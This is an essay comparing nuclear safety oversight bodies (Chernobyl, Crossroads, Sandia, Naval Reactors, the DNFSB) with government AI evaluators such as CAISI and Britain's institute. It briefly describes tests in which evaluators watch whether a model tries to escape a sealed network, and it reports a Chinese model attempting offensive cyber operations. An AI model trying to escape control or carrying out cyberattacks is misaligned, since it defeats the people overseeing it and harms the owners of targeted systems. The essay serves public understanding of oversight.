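The Soviet RBMK was a large, water-cooled power reactor with a graphite core, developed from reactors that made plutonium for weapons. Its design had two dangerous features. The cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that drive a chain reaction, so the reaction could speed up when the water boiled away. The control rods also had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. When operators inserted rods from near the top of the core to shut the reactor down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which could briefly raise the power there.

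In November 1975, fuel overheated in the first reactor at the Leningrad plant, a fuel channel failed, and radioactive material escaped. In its 1992 report INSAG-7, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, judged that the accident had already revealed major weaknesses in the RBMK reactor design. The designers made only limited changes. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that ran the weapons program, and the staff at Chernobyl, which came under a different ministry, did not learn the nature and causes of the accident.

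Start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the problem with the control rods in 1983. According to INSAG-7, the chief design organization told the other RBMK plants that it would restrict how many rods operators could withdraw completely. It never imposed the restriction, and the matter seems to have been forgotten. Many of the people responsible apparently believed that the conditions in which the problem mattered would never arise.

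On 26 April 1986, during an electrical test at Chernobyl, the operators ran the fourth reactor at low power with nearly all its control rods withdrawn, then pressed the shutdown button. The power surged and destroyed the reactor. INSAG-7 concluded that the shutdown itself may have been the decisive factor in the accident. The operators had broken a rule that the equivalent of at least 15 rods must stay in the core, but nobody had told them that the shutdown system could be dangerous below that limit. They thought the rule was meant to keep the power even across the core.

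Soviet officials told an international meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that the operators caused the Chernobyl accident by violating their instructions, and the advisory group's first report that year largely accepted this. Its members depended on what the Soviet delegation chose to tell them about the reactor's design. By 1992 they had reports from Soviet specialists who were free to criticize the design, and they withdrew several of the charges against the operators. For example, they accepted that no rule had forbidden running the reactor at very low power. Nikolai Shteynberg, who led the commission that wrote one of those reports, had worked at Chernobyl and may have sympathized with its staff, but tests at Ignalina had independently demonstrated the fault in the control rods. INSAG-7, the group's 1992 report, still criticized the operators' conduct and blamed a poor safety culture throughout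 the Soviet nuclear industry.

### What secrecy removed

The cases contain all four outcomes, sometimes in a single program:

| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Finding altered | Thompsett's opinion on the sheep; possibly the AEC's dose maps |
| Finding withheld | The Hanford lamb results, on Christensen's account; Penney's full report; the causes of the Leningrad accident |
| Finding ignored | Cockcroft's advice on filters, until late in construction; the control-rod fault found in 1983 |
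| Danger unknown | Iodine-131 in milk during the 1953 tests; small patches of intense fallout, which Seth held that nobody knew about until 1957 |

The last row needs careful reading, because an organization can fail to know something that its own staff could have worked out. The AEC's scientists at Hanford were studying the effects of radioactive iodine on grazing animals while its test staff were not treating the iodine in milk as a hazard. People at one level of an organization may also know about a danger that people at another level don't. The RBMK's designers ignored a finding, so the operators at Chernobyl faced a danger they had never heard of.

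An altered finding is the easiest of these to correct if someone outside the program can repeat the work, but secrecy mostly prevented that. When a member of Parliament asked for a completely independent committee in 1957, Macmillan replied that all the real experts were employed, one way or another, under the Authority. He had therefore asked Alexander Fleck, an outsider with a general knowledge of science, to lead the follow-up committees. An independent Medical Research Council committee did comment on the measures to protect workers and the public, a subject on which expertise existed outside the Authority.

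Outsiders in Utah could examine tissue, but they had no comparable way to check the AEC's dose estimates or its unpublished experiments. Christensen wrote that the AEC had "a virtual monopoly of knowledge" compared with the ranchers, their lawyers and the court. His own experience supports this, since in 1956 he had found it unthinkable that investigators who suspected dangerous fallout would give anything but their best objective opinion.

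Some of this secrecy had a sound military purpose. Data on a reactor's fuel and output can reveal how much plutonium a country is making, so Britain had reason to protect parts of the Penney report. Measurements of iodine in milk or of stillborn lambs reveal much less about a bomb. Yet when the Public Health Service proposed a study of Utah schoolchildren in 1965, an AEC official who thought the study rested on fallacies asked Dunham what they should do about it. They decided not to try to stop it, because interfering might do the AEC more harm than good.

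## Safety offices with the power to stop work

The veterinarians who blamed fallout for the sheep deaths in Utah lost their argument with the AEC. Other American nuclear safety officials have won theirs, though some waited years for an answer. Their formal power varied widely, and the official who won fastest had almost none.

### Crossroads, 1946

In July 1946 a task force under Admiral William Blandy exploded two atomic bombs among more than 90 target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The tests, called Operation Crossroads, mattered greatly to the Navy because many people thought the bomb had made warships obsolete. The task force said in an official account, quoted by the National Park Service, that it wanted "to keep the ships afloat, propellers turning, guns firing".

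The second bomb, Baker, exploded underwater on 25 July and drenched the fleet in radioactive water. Most of the ships stayed afloat, but nobody could safely live on them. Within days Blandy's crews began scrubbing them, partly so that he could use them in a third test.

Stafford Warren, an Army doctor from the wartime bomb project, was the task force's radiation safety adviser. He could warn Blandy but could not give orders to the crews. At first he wrote to his wife that the cleaning would be complete by 14 August. He then found growing signs of plutonium on the ships. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which are dangerous inside the body but which the usual field instruments could hardly detect. The National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington, published his warning that nobody could clean the ships quickly "without exposing personnel seriously to radiation". Blandy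 and his officers were slow to accept it because they did not understand how a spotless deck could be dangerous. Warren kept pressing, and Blandy had reluctantly stopped the work by 10 August, sixteen days after the explosion.

A popular story says Warren finally persuaded the admiral with an image that a radioactive fish from the lagoon had made of itself on photographic film. The story needs better confirmation, but it would explain how the admiral came to accept the danger of radiation after doubting hazards he couldn't see.

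Some later studies suggested that Warren had overestimated the danger, and critics called him too cautious. His instruments were poor. William Myers, one of his radiation monitors, thought nobody had suffered permanent injury but that many men had probably received more radiation than the instruments recorded. Nobody seriously tried to find out who had taken radioactive material into their bodies, so it is hard to say how much harm Warren prevented. The Navy also lost fairly little from the halt, since most of the ships were surplus or captured vessels and the Joint Chiefs of Staff soon postponed the third test indefinitely for other reasons.

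### Sandia and the older bombs

Engineers at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, asked for something much more expensive. In 1966 and 1968 bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland, and the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. It had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash.

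No test could show that a weapon met the second figure. Engineers would have to put about three million weapons through accidents without a detonation to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below one in a million. The military's accident record was also weak evidence. The Pentagon later listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Even if all 32 had been equal tests of a complete weapon, which they were not, the record would rule out only a risk above about 9 percent per accident.

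Sandia's engineers therefore looked for designs whose safety did not depend on such estimates. They put the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that kept out stray electricity. A switch in the barrier would close only if it received a complicated signal that an accident was very unlikely to produce. Other essential parts would fail in a fire before the barrier did, leaving the weapon inoperable. The first bombs with this system entered service in the second half of the 1970s.

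The older bombs stayed in service without it. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* explains that most bombs carried by aircraft had been designed for long storage and brief transport, and that the military began using them differently in the early 1960s. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, reviewed the stockpile and concluded that nobody could keep assuming these weapons were safe, though he did not claim to have shown that they were unsafe.

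His vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed, and they briefed Sandia's senior managers in February 1974. Some managers were indifferent and others hostile. Opponents argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that modifying the bombs would imply Sandia had been wrong about safety for years. They also refused to spend research money on bombs already in service. Fowler warned the AEC in a letter later that year.

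Replacing old weapons gradually was a reasonable plan if it went quickly, but it went slowly. Peurifoy wanted evidence that a bomb would survive a fire safely, while his opponents wanted evidence that it would not. Nobody could confidently supply either, and because the burden of proof favored delay, the bombs stayed where they were.

Peurifoy's colleague Stan Spray looked for evidence that officials could see for themselves. He showed them charred circuit boards, because burned insulation can carry current to parts it was supposed to protect. Sandia gave this briefing to more than 5,000 people between 1975 and 1990. Stevens (2001), who ran the laboratory's nuclear safety department, recounts the work in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. The National Security Archive (2022), which obtained his history, quotes his view that the risk of an accidental detonation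 "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

Presidential and departmental reviews in 1985 and 1988 took up the same concerns. By the end of 1988, fourteen years after Fowler's letter, the government had modified the B28 and B53 bombs that bombers carried on alert, but the modified bombs still did not meet modern criteria. In June 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the SRAM-A, an older nuclear missile, taken off bombers on alert.

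That December three physicists reported to the House Armed Services Committee that some warheads carried a greater risk of accidental detonation than people had believed. They recommended giving every weapon in the stockpile the modern electrical safety system. Sidney Drell, the panel's chairman, was a prominent supporter of arms control, and John Foster had run a weapons laboratory, so neither side could easily dismiss the panel. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, another report to Congress from this period, rated each weapon from A to D, so members who could not follow the engineering could still see the differences.

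By then the Cold War was ending, and in 1991 President Bush took all the bombers off alert. Peurifoy's campaign had clearly convinced people before that. But some of the older weapons were retired because the country no longer needed them, and the two causes are hard to separate.

### The Navy's reactor office

The Sandia engineers could not spend the money or withdraw the bombs. One office in the Navy's reactor program has the equivalent powers. Naval Reactors, which Admiral Hyman Rickover ran from its start in the late 1940s until 1982, approves the design of each reactor, oversees its construction, trains its operators and is responsible for its safety until disposal. It has no separate safety department for the engineers to overrule. Its director can keep a reactor shut down until he is satisfied with the machinery and the crew. He normally serves eight years, longer than most officials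 who might want to pressure him, and answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department.

The office also has its own money. In his 2026 statement to the Senate, Energy Secretary Chris Wright listed $2.39 billion for the naval program separately from funds for the nuclear stockpile.

The program says it has never had a reactor accident, though most of the detailed evidence is secret and comes from the office itself. Investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia cited Naval Reactors as a model when they urged NASA to create a technical authority independent of its launch schedule.

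Having the same office run a program and judge its safety does not guarantee safety. The AEC also did both for its bomb tests, with poor results in Utah. At least one important difference is that the sailors Naval Reactors trains live beside the reactors, while the AEC's fallout landed on ranchers who had no part in its decisions.

An office that is cautious about reactor safety can still increase other dangers. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought flooding had probably caused the reactor to shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to climb. Rickover's office afterwards shortened the procedure for restarting the reactor.

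### A safety board that can only recommend

In 1988, after revelations of dangerous conditions at several plants that make nuclear weapons, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a separate agency with up to five expert members appointed by the president. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's investigative arm, GAO, describes the board as the only federal agency that provides independent safety oversight at these sites.

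The Board cannot close a plant. The department does not have to follow the Board's recommendations, according to the trade newsletter Weapons Complex Monitor, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each formal one. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation about the tritium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The Board then asked for annual reports on safety improvements there, and the department missed the deadline for one in April 2026.

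The Board's work depends on access to the plants and their records. By law, the secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. In 2018 the department issued an order claiming more control over what the Board could see. Congress objected and in 2021 told the two agencies to write an agreement, which they signed in February 2022.

The agreement seems to have worked for about three years. DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had denied it nothing in the first half of 2025. Six months later, DNFSB (2026) again reported no formal denials but complained of delays. In July 2026, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials and called its access problems "the most significant in its history".

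Most of the eight came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons program. (NNSA also houses Naval Reactors; the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* lists the Navy's reactors and fuel among NNSA's duties.) NNSA shut the Board's staff out of a regular safety call among its sites and out of planning meetings for nuclear experiments in Nevada. It also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads.

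In March NNSA had also paused a Board review of electrical testers at Pantex while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction. A faulty tester can send stray current into a nuclear explosive, the kind of hazard that had worried Sandia's engineers.

The department's main argument, set out by senior officials in a memorandum of 10 March 2026, is that the secretary can refuse material outside the Board's legal remit. NNSA has since blacked out passages that it says do not concern defense nuclear facilities, and called other papers unfinished or internal. Agencies need some privacy to discuss drafts, and the Board has no general right to inspect everything the department does, but it cannot judge whether a hidden passage bears on safety without reading it. DNFSB (2026) replied on 29 April that the law leaves this judgment to the Board, and lets the secretary refuse only individuals who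 lack a clearance or do not need the access for their work. The law's wording favors the Board. Wright had not answered by July, and Neugeboren (2026) reported in November that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

### One member and new rules

Some department officials also argued that they did not have to respond because the Board lacked a quorum, the three members required for formal decisions. The Board answered that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

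The shortage of members began before the second Trump administration. DNFSB's *Press Releases* record the loss of a quorum in October 2023, under President Biden. According to DNFSB OIG (2025), the Board's inspector general, the Board had not had all five members since before the pandemic, and it fell to two when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Thomas Summers left that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027. GAO notes that members can no longer stay on after their terms in most cases, because Congress restricted the practice in a law for fiscal year 2020. GAO also attributes an earlier decline in the Board's effectiveness largely to quarrels among its members.

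GAO, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, warned that the Board could offer "only nonbinding advice" after a year without a quorum. The department could always reject the Board's recommendations, but it had to do so publicly, whereas it can ignore advice without explanation. A president can therefore weaken the Board considerably just by leaving its seats empty.

The Board's remaining staff are still useful. When government funding lapsed in fiscal year 2026, NNSA sent most of its federal employees home while contractors continued nuclear work, and DNFSB (2026) says its oversight continued. The Board also still speaks publicly. Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, reports the Board's warning that a June fire in the laboratory's plutonium building was the fourth preventable glove box fire since 2023. A glove box is a sealed cabinet for handling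 dangerous material.

The department has been rewriting its safety rules. The Board asked for any draft changes to the rule that protects workers from radiation, and for a memorandum on dropping the principle that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable". As of April, it had received neither. It also said the department had stopped using its normal system for letting the Board and the department's own safety experts comment on drafts.

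On 13 August 2026 the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four. The department says it is replacing box-ticking with accountability for results. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), by the Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns on nuclear weapons, says the purpose "appears to be to weaken safety regulations". In November, senior Democrats on the appropriations committees asked the department's inspector general to examine the changes, including what they described as the end of standardized reporting of accidents and injuries.

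Some old rules may well have been more of a burden than a benefit, and having fewer of them would not necessarily lead to more accidents. But managing by results requires good records of the results. If the Democrats are right about the reporting, the department has made it harder to check whether its approach works.

### Comparing the four

| | Warren, 1946 | Sandia engineers, 1974–90 | Naval Reactors | DNFSB |
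|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power to stop work** | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Separate budget** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Separate reporting line** | No, he advised Blandy | No, they answered to Sandia's managers | Partly, to both the Navy and the Energy Department | Yes |
| **Public voice** | No | Very little | Limited by secrecy | Yes |
| **Evidence a layman could see** | Perhaps the fish | Charred circuit boards | Seldom needed, since it can give orders | Sometimes, as with fires |
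| **Result** | Halt after 16 days | First major changes after about 14 years | No reactor accident, by its own account | Many changes over three decades; access refused in 2026 |

The first two columns are nearly identical, yet Warren waited about two weeks for agreement and the Sandia engineers waited more than a decade. The five conditions cannot explain that difference, but the sacrifice involved in agreeing might. Blandy gave up some contaminated surplus ships, while the Air Force would have had to take working bombs off its alert aircraft.

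The Board has the most formal independence but still cannot see everything it asks for. Naval Reactors has the best record and is the only one that can stop work, so its design appeals to people who propose a similar power over AI systems. But it also had Rickover's leadership for more than thirty years, carefully selected crews and plenty of money, and any of these could account for much of its success.

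Four cases are far too few to separate such causes. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table covers only three or four of them. These cases are also well known partly because something dramatic happened in them. Historians have less reason to write about a safety official who stopped work over a false alarm, or one who raised a doubt once and let it drop. A fair test of any of these designs would have to include both kinds of case.

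## What has happened to government AI evaluators

Government staff in the United States and Britain test the most advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, but they cannot stop a company from releasing one. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board likewise can only make recommendations, but it has a legal right of access to the plants it reviews, while the AI testers have access only because companies voluntarily agree to it.

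The American office has changed its name twice since mid-2025 and lost two directors in 2026. Unnamed officials say the White House also told it to stop publishing its assessments. No document or witness has yet shown that anyone altered a test result.

### What an evaluator does

A safety evaluator tests whether an AI system is dangerous and reports the result to those who decide on its use. The work often begins before release, when a company gives the evaluator access to a new model, the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. The evaluator then gives the model tasks that correspond to particular dangers. The model might have to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software, or solve a laboratory problem that someone making a biological weapon would face. To test for loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people running it, an evaluator might give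 the model a job inside a sealed computer network and watch whether it tries to get out.

The evaluator tells officials what the model can do and tells the company about any weaknesses so it can fix them before release. The American agreements allow tests after release as well, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) says American evaluators also study chemical weapons and whether hostile actors could corrupt the data used to train American systems. Only a government can run some of the tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave CNN the example of checking whether a model contains classified information and might leak it (Gold, *‘It feels like early COVID’*).

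Evaluation results rarely settle what to do. A model that breaks into a test network in three attempts out of ten may be too dangerous to release, or it may add little to the tools criminals already have. Evaluators have to make that judgment for a company that has usually spent a great deal on the model and a government that may want it released before a Chinese competitor's.

### From the AI Safety Institute to the June order

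The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department after a 2023 executive order, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office kept testing and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

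Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over the center in April 2026 and left after four days. Anthropic was then feuding with the administration, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had abruptly asked Burns to resign and that some officials blamed the feud (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times).

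A government could reasonably hesitate to put a company's recent employee in charge of testing that company and its competitors, but this one knew where Burns had worked when it hired him. Nobody has reported that his removal was connected to a test result, so his colleagues learned less from it about unwelcome findings than about unwelcome employers.

On 5 May the center, now led by Chris Fall, announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models. The announcement disappeared from its website a few days later. Gold, citing unnamed sources, reports that the White House wanted it removed because it would conflict with an order President Trump was about to sign.

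Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to a letter from Republican Senator Ted Budd (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian computer networks to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. They would also decide how powerful a model had to be for the process to cover it, and the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The program is voluntary. A Semafor column in August said the government was asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release and did not plan to publish the details of its framework.

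Within about a week of the order, the Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. No named source confirmed this. A White House spokeswoman responded that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the whole administration was working together. In August, Gold added that officials had told the center to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies.

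Some of the sources for these stories may have taken sides in the dispute. Several officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so they had a motive to present his instruction as an attack on the center. Later reporting supports the main point. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

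### Tests with little influence

The center kept testing after it stopped publishing, but officials did not have to use its work. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, and it kept the controls in place for nearly three weeks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Fall received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved and that his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and the tests apparently had little influence on it.

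Rovner would call this neglect, since nobody is known to have asked the center for a different finding. But because publication had halted, outsiders could not tell whether the center's tests supported the ban, contradicted it or had no bearing on it.

In July the White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a program that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department took part. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes the omission.

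Despite the reported halt, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released a preliminary assessment that month of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" offensive cyber operations. The June instruction was therefore not a complete and permanent ban. It may have lapsed by then, or it may never have covered joint work with the British on a Chinese model.

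The assessments that members of Congress and journalists mention by name are all of Chinese models, including two DeepSeek systems, one from Z.ai, and Kimi K3. If the government publishes the faults of Chinese models and withholds those of American ones, readers get a lopsided comparison even when every published finding is correct. That would be politicization by Pillar's definition if it misled them. There is also an innocent explanation. Anyone can download these Chinese models, so evaluators can report on them without breaking a promise of confidentiality to a company.

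The cuts also affected the center's work on China. In a letter on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under the administration's own AI plan, the center was supposed to study these subjects and publish "as appropriate".

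### Fall's departure

Khanna's letter also contains conflicting accounts of Fall's departure. In one passage he wrote that Fall had resigned in July, and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The two articles about the center that he cites there do not support the claim that Fall was ousted. The Journal's story appeared in June, while Fall was still in his post, and Transformer's article does not mention his departure.

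The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation without giving a reason. In Axios' *Scoop*, a department official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman, who heads the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also became the center's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the center still had none. Fall may have been forced out, but no public evidence shows it.

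### Moving toward the White House

The center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn, after Trump ordered the government to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The story, which CNA published as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, cites an unnamed White House official, who said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

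A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center six months earlier, which would be about April, when Burns lost his job. If that date is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage the center when he told it to stop publishing. His instruction would then look less like outside interference, since managers ordinarily decide what an office publishes. The White House would also have been helping to run the center well before the public heard about it.

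The AP's November story describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the center's officials had recently been asked "to informally report" to an unnamed White House office. The two accounts may concern the same change or different ones. An informal reporting line is harder to oversee than a transfer because the Commerce Department remains formally answerable for the center while someone else gives the instructions.

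Cairncross lost his own post soon afterwards. On 20 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that Kirsten Davies would succeed him. Three days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would run the office while Davies sought Senate confirmation. If the October plan went ahead, some of the government's AI evaluators now answer in part to the head of American intelligence.

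Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI policy. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That makes the report due about 12 February 2027, though the deadline can be extended. The task force must cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

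The Force has also asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". David Sacks, who co-chairs the advisers, has warned that overzealous testing could slow the industry. His views do not determine the council's conclusions, but the choice of reviewers mattered a good deal in 1976, when the board that wanted tougher estimates of the Soviet Union helped pick Team B.

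The evidence for each step varies:

| Step in 2026 | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Burns leaves, April | He held the post for four days | The White House asked him to resign, because of Anthropic in some officials' view |
| Announcement of new agreements disappears, May | The center published it, then removed it | The White House requested the removal |
| Publication stops, June | The White House neither confirmed nor denied an instruction | Cairncross and others gave the instruction |
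| Fall leaves, July | He resigned | The post was always temporary |
| Closer ties to the White House, October–November | No public order | Three officials to move; staff to report informally |

### Reasons for secrecy and for closeness

There are good reasons for secrecy in this work. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help others repeat the attack, and a test loses much of its value once developers can train a model on the questions. The Semafor column argues that early access is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber weapons and defenses, which it would want to keep private anyway. Budd accepted that foreign powers might steal or sabotage American technology and thought the NSA's expertise was critical, but he still asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

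According to Budd's summary, the June order classifies only the measurement of cyber abilities. It gives no reason to withhold findings about bias, reliability or loss of control, and even a cyber finding can be safe to publish in general terms, as the Kimi K3 assessment was. The Semafor writer concedes that nobody approves medicines or cars through secret tests, and that a hidden process does not inspire confidence. He thinks critics' main mistake is supposing that the government has much to hide.

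The case for having the center work closer to the White House is the one Kendall and Gates made for having intelligence analysts work closer to policymakers. Nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to the center, and in June hardly anyone did. Some people told the AP that being near the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Others feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

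It is unclear, though, which findings the White House would prefer. Sacks worries about delays to new products, while Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight. Some AI analysts expected security officials to be harder on the companies than CAISI had been. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the center, perhaps because it trusted the center's technical judgment or preferred a familiar tester.

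The Force's leaders have been clearer. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* cites officials who say the Force's charter leaves managing risk mainly to industry, and it quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high". He may be right, but an evaluator who reads this knows which kind of finding will be unwelcome, and Pillar thinks this is mostly how analysts learn what their leaders want.

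### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. Congress gives the American center $10 million a year, and the center has borrowed another $10 million from a government technology fund, spread over two years. Some reports count only the money from Congress, while others add the borrowed money, for a total of about $15 million a year. The AP says the British budget is about eight times the smaller figure, and Transformer says it is almost six times the larger one, so both put it between $80 million and $90 million. The American center has about 30 staff, and the British institute has more than three times as many.

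The British institute also relies on voluntary access and has no power to regulate, but more of its work is publicly visible. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately, but readers can't tell from those documents.

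The institute is also close to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from Britain's electronic intelligence agency. This counts against the idea that closeness to leaders is enough to silence evaluators. But no prime minister is known to have had a strong reason to suppress one of the institute's findings, so its independence has not been seriously tested.

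British ministers did change what the institute looks for. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. An elected government is entitled to set such priorities, and Kyle announced the change openly. But the effect on the public record is a little like that of MACV's 1967 removal of the militia from its count of enemy forces, because a danger that nobody measures does not show up in the results.

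Evaluators in both countries could have a firmer legal footing. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the American center's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million. The bill would make the center harder to rename or sideline, though Transformer points out that it would mostly let the center continue its current work. A broader draft bill would authorize $100 million.

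### The Pentagon's test office

An older American test office suffered cuts even though it was established by law. Congress created the Pentagon office in 1983 to oversee operational testing, which checks whether a weapon works in realistic conditions when ordinary troops use it. Congress wanted someone other than the services buying the weapons to judge the results, and it required the office to report to lawmakers every year. The office's work includes weapons that use AI.

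In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military officers and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The next month CNN reported, citing unnamed current and former officials, that one motive was the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, Trump's missile defense project. Some of the office's work may well have duplicated the services' own tests, but a review aimed at duplication would normally list the tests the office could safely stop checking.

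The office still has to report to Congress, which the law does not require of CAISI. But with half the staff, it cannot examine as many weapons as thoroughly. The staff cut weakens oversight without anyone changing a finding, as an empty seat on the nuclear safety board does.

### China's state evaluators

Chinese regulators, unlike the American and British evaluators, can make a company pass a security assessment before it offers a generative AI service to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require the assessment, along with registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China, for services that could influence opinion. Companies test their models against banks of questions, and officials run their own checks.

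A technical standard issued for these assessments in 2024 lists 31 risks, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values". A model can fail for giving a true answer that is politically unacceptable. The leaders' preferences are part of the test, so nobody needs to pressure the evaluator afterwards. Under the standard, developers should also watch for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but these have no comparable pass mark.

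Some Chinese institutions do study those dangers. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing severe AI risks. Several leading universities and laboratories also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched that February as a counterpart to the Western institutes. The association is more a network of existing bodies than a testing agency, and it is unclear how much its members' findings affect regulators' decisions. The government publishes the names of services that have passed testing and registered, but does not routinely publish their test results.

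## Why AI safety evaluation is easy to bend, and what makes it harder

An official who wanted a milder verdict on an AI system would seldom need to alter a test result. People choose which dangers to test for, how hard to look for them, how to score the answers, what score counts as dangerous, how confidently to word the finding and how much of it to release. Each choice can change the verdict without anyone making a false statement, and evaluators control only some of them.

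### Six choices and who makes them

Governments and companies agree on which dangers a government office tests. In May 2026 CAISI said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. Private evaluators usually have less say over what they test. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the companies building the most advanced models largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public sees.

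Elicitation is evaluators' effort to draw out a system's full ability. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluators had only two days, a restricted version and clumsy instructions. Developers often give the American center versions with fewer safeguards, which helps, but evaluators are still limited by the time and access they get.

The company that develops an AI model usually sets the threshold for calling it dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates three new models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below "High" for the ability to improve AI itself. OpenAI defined these levels, and it had little choice because nobody else has supplied an accepted set. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that Europe's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the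 art" methods for estimating risk, although experts do not agree on what those are.

| Choice | Who usually controls it | How it could soften a verdict |
|---|---|---|
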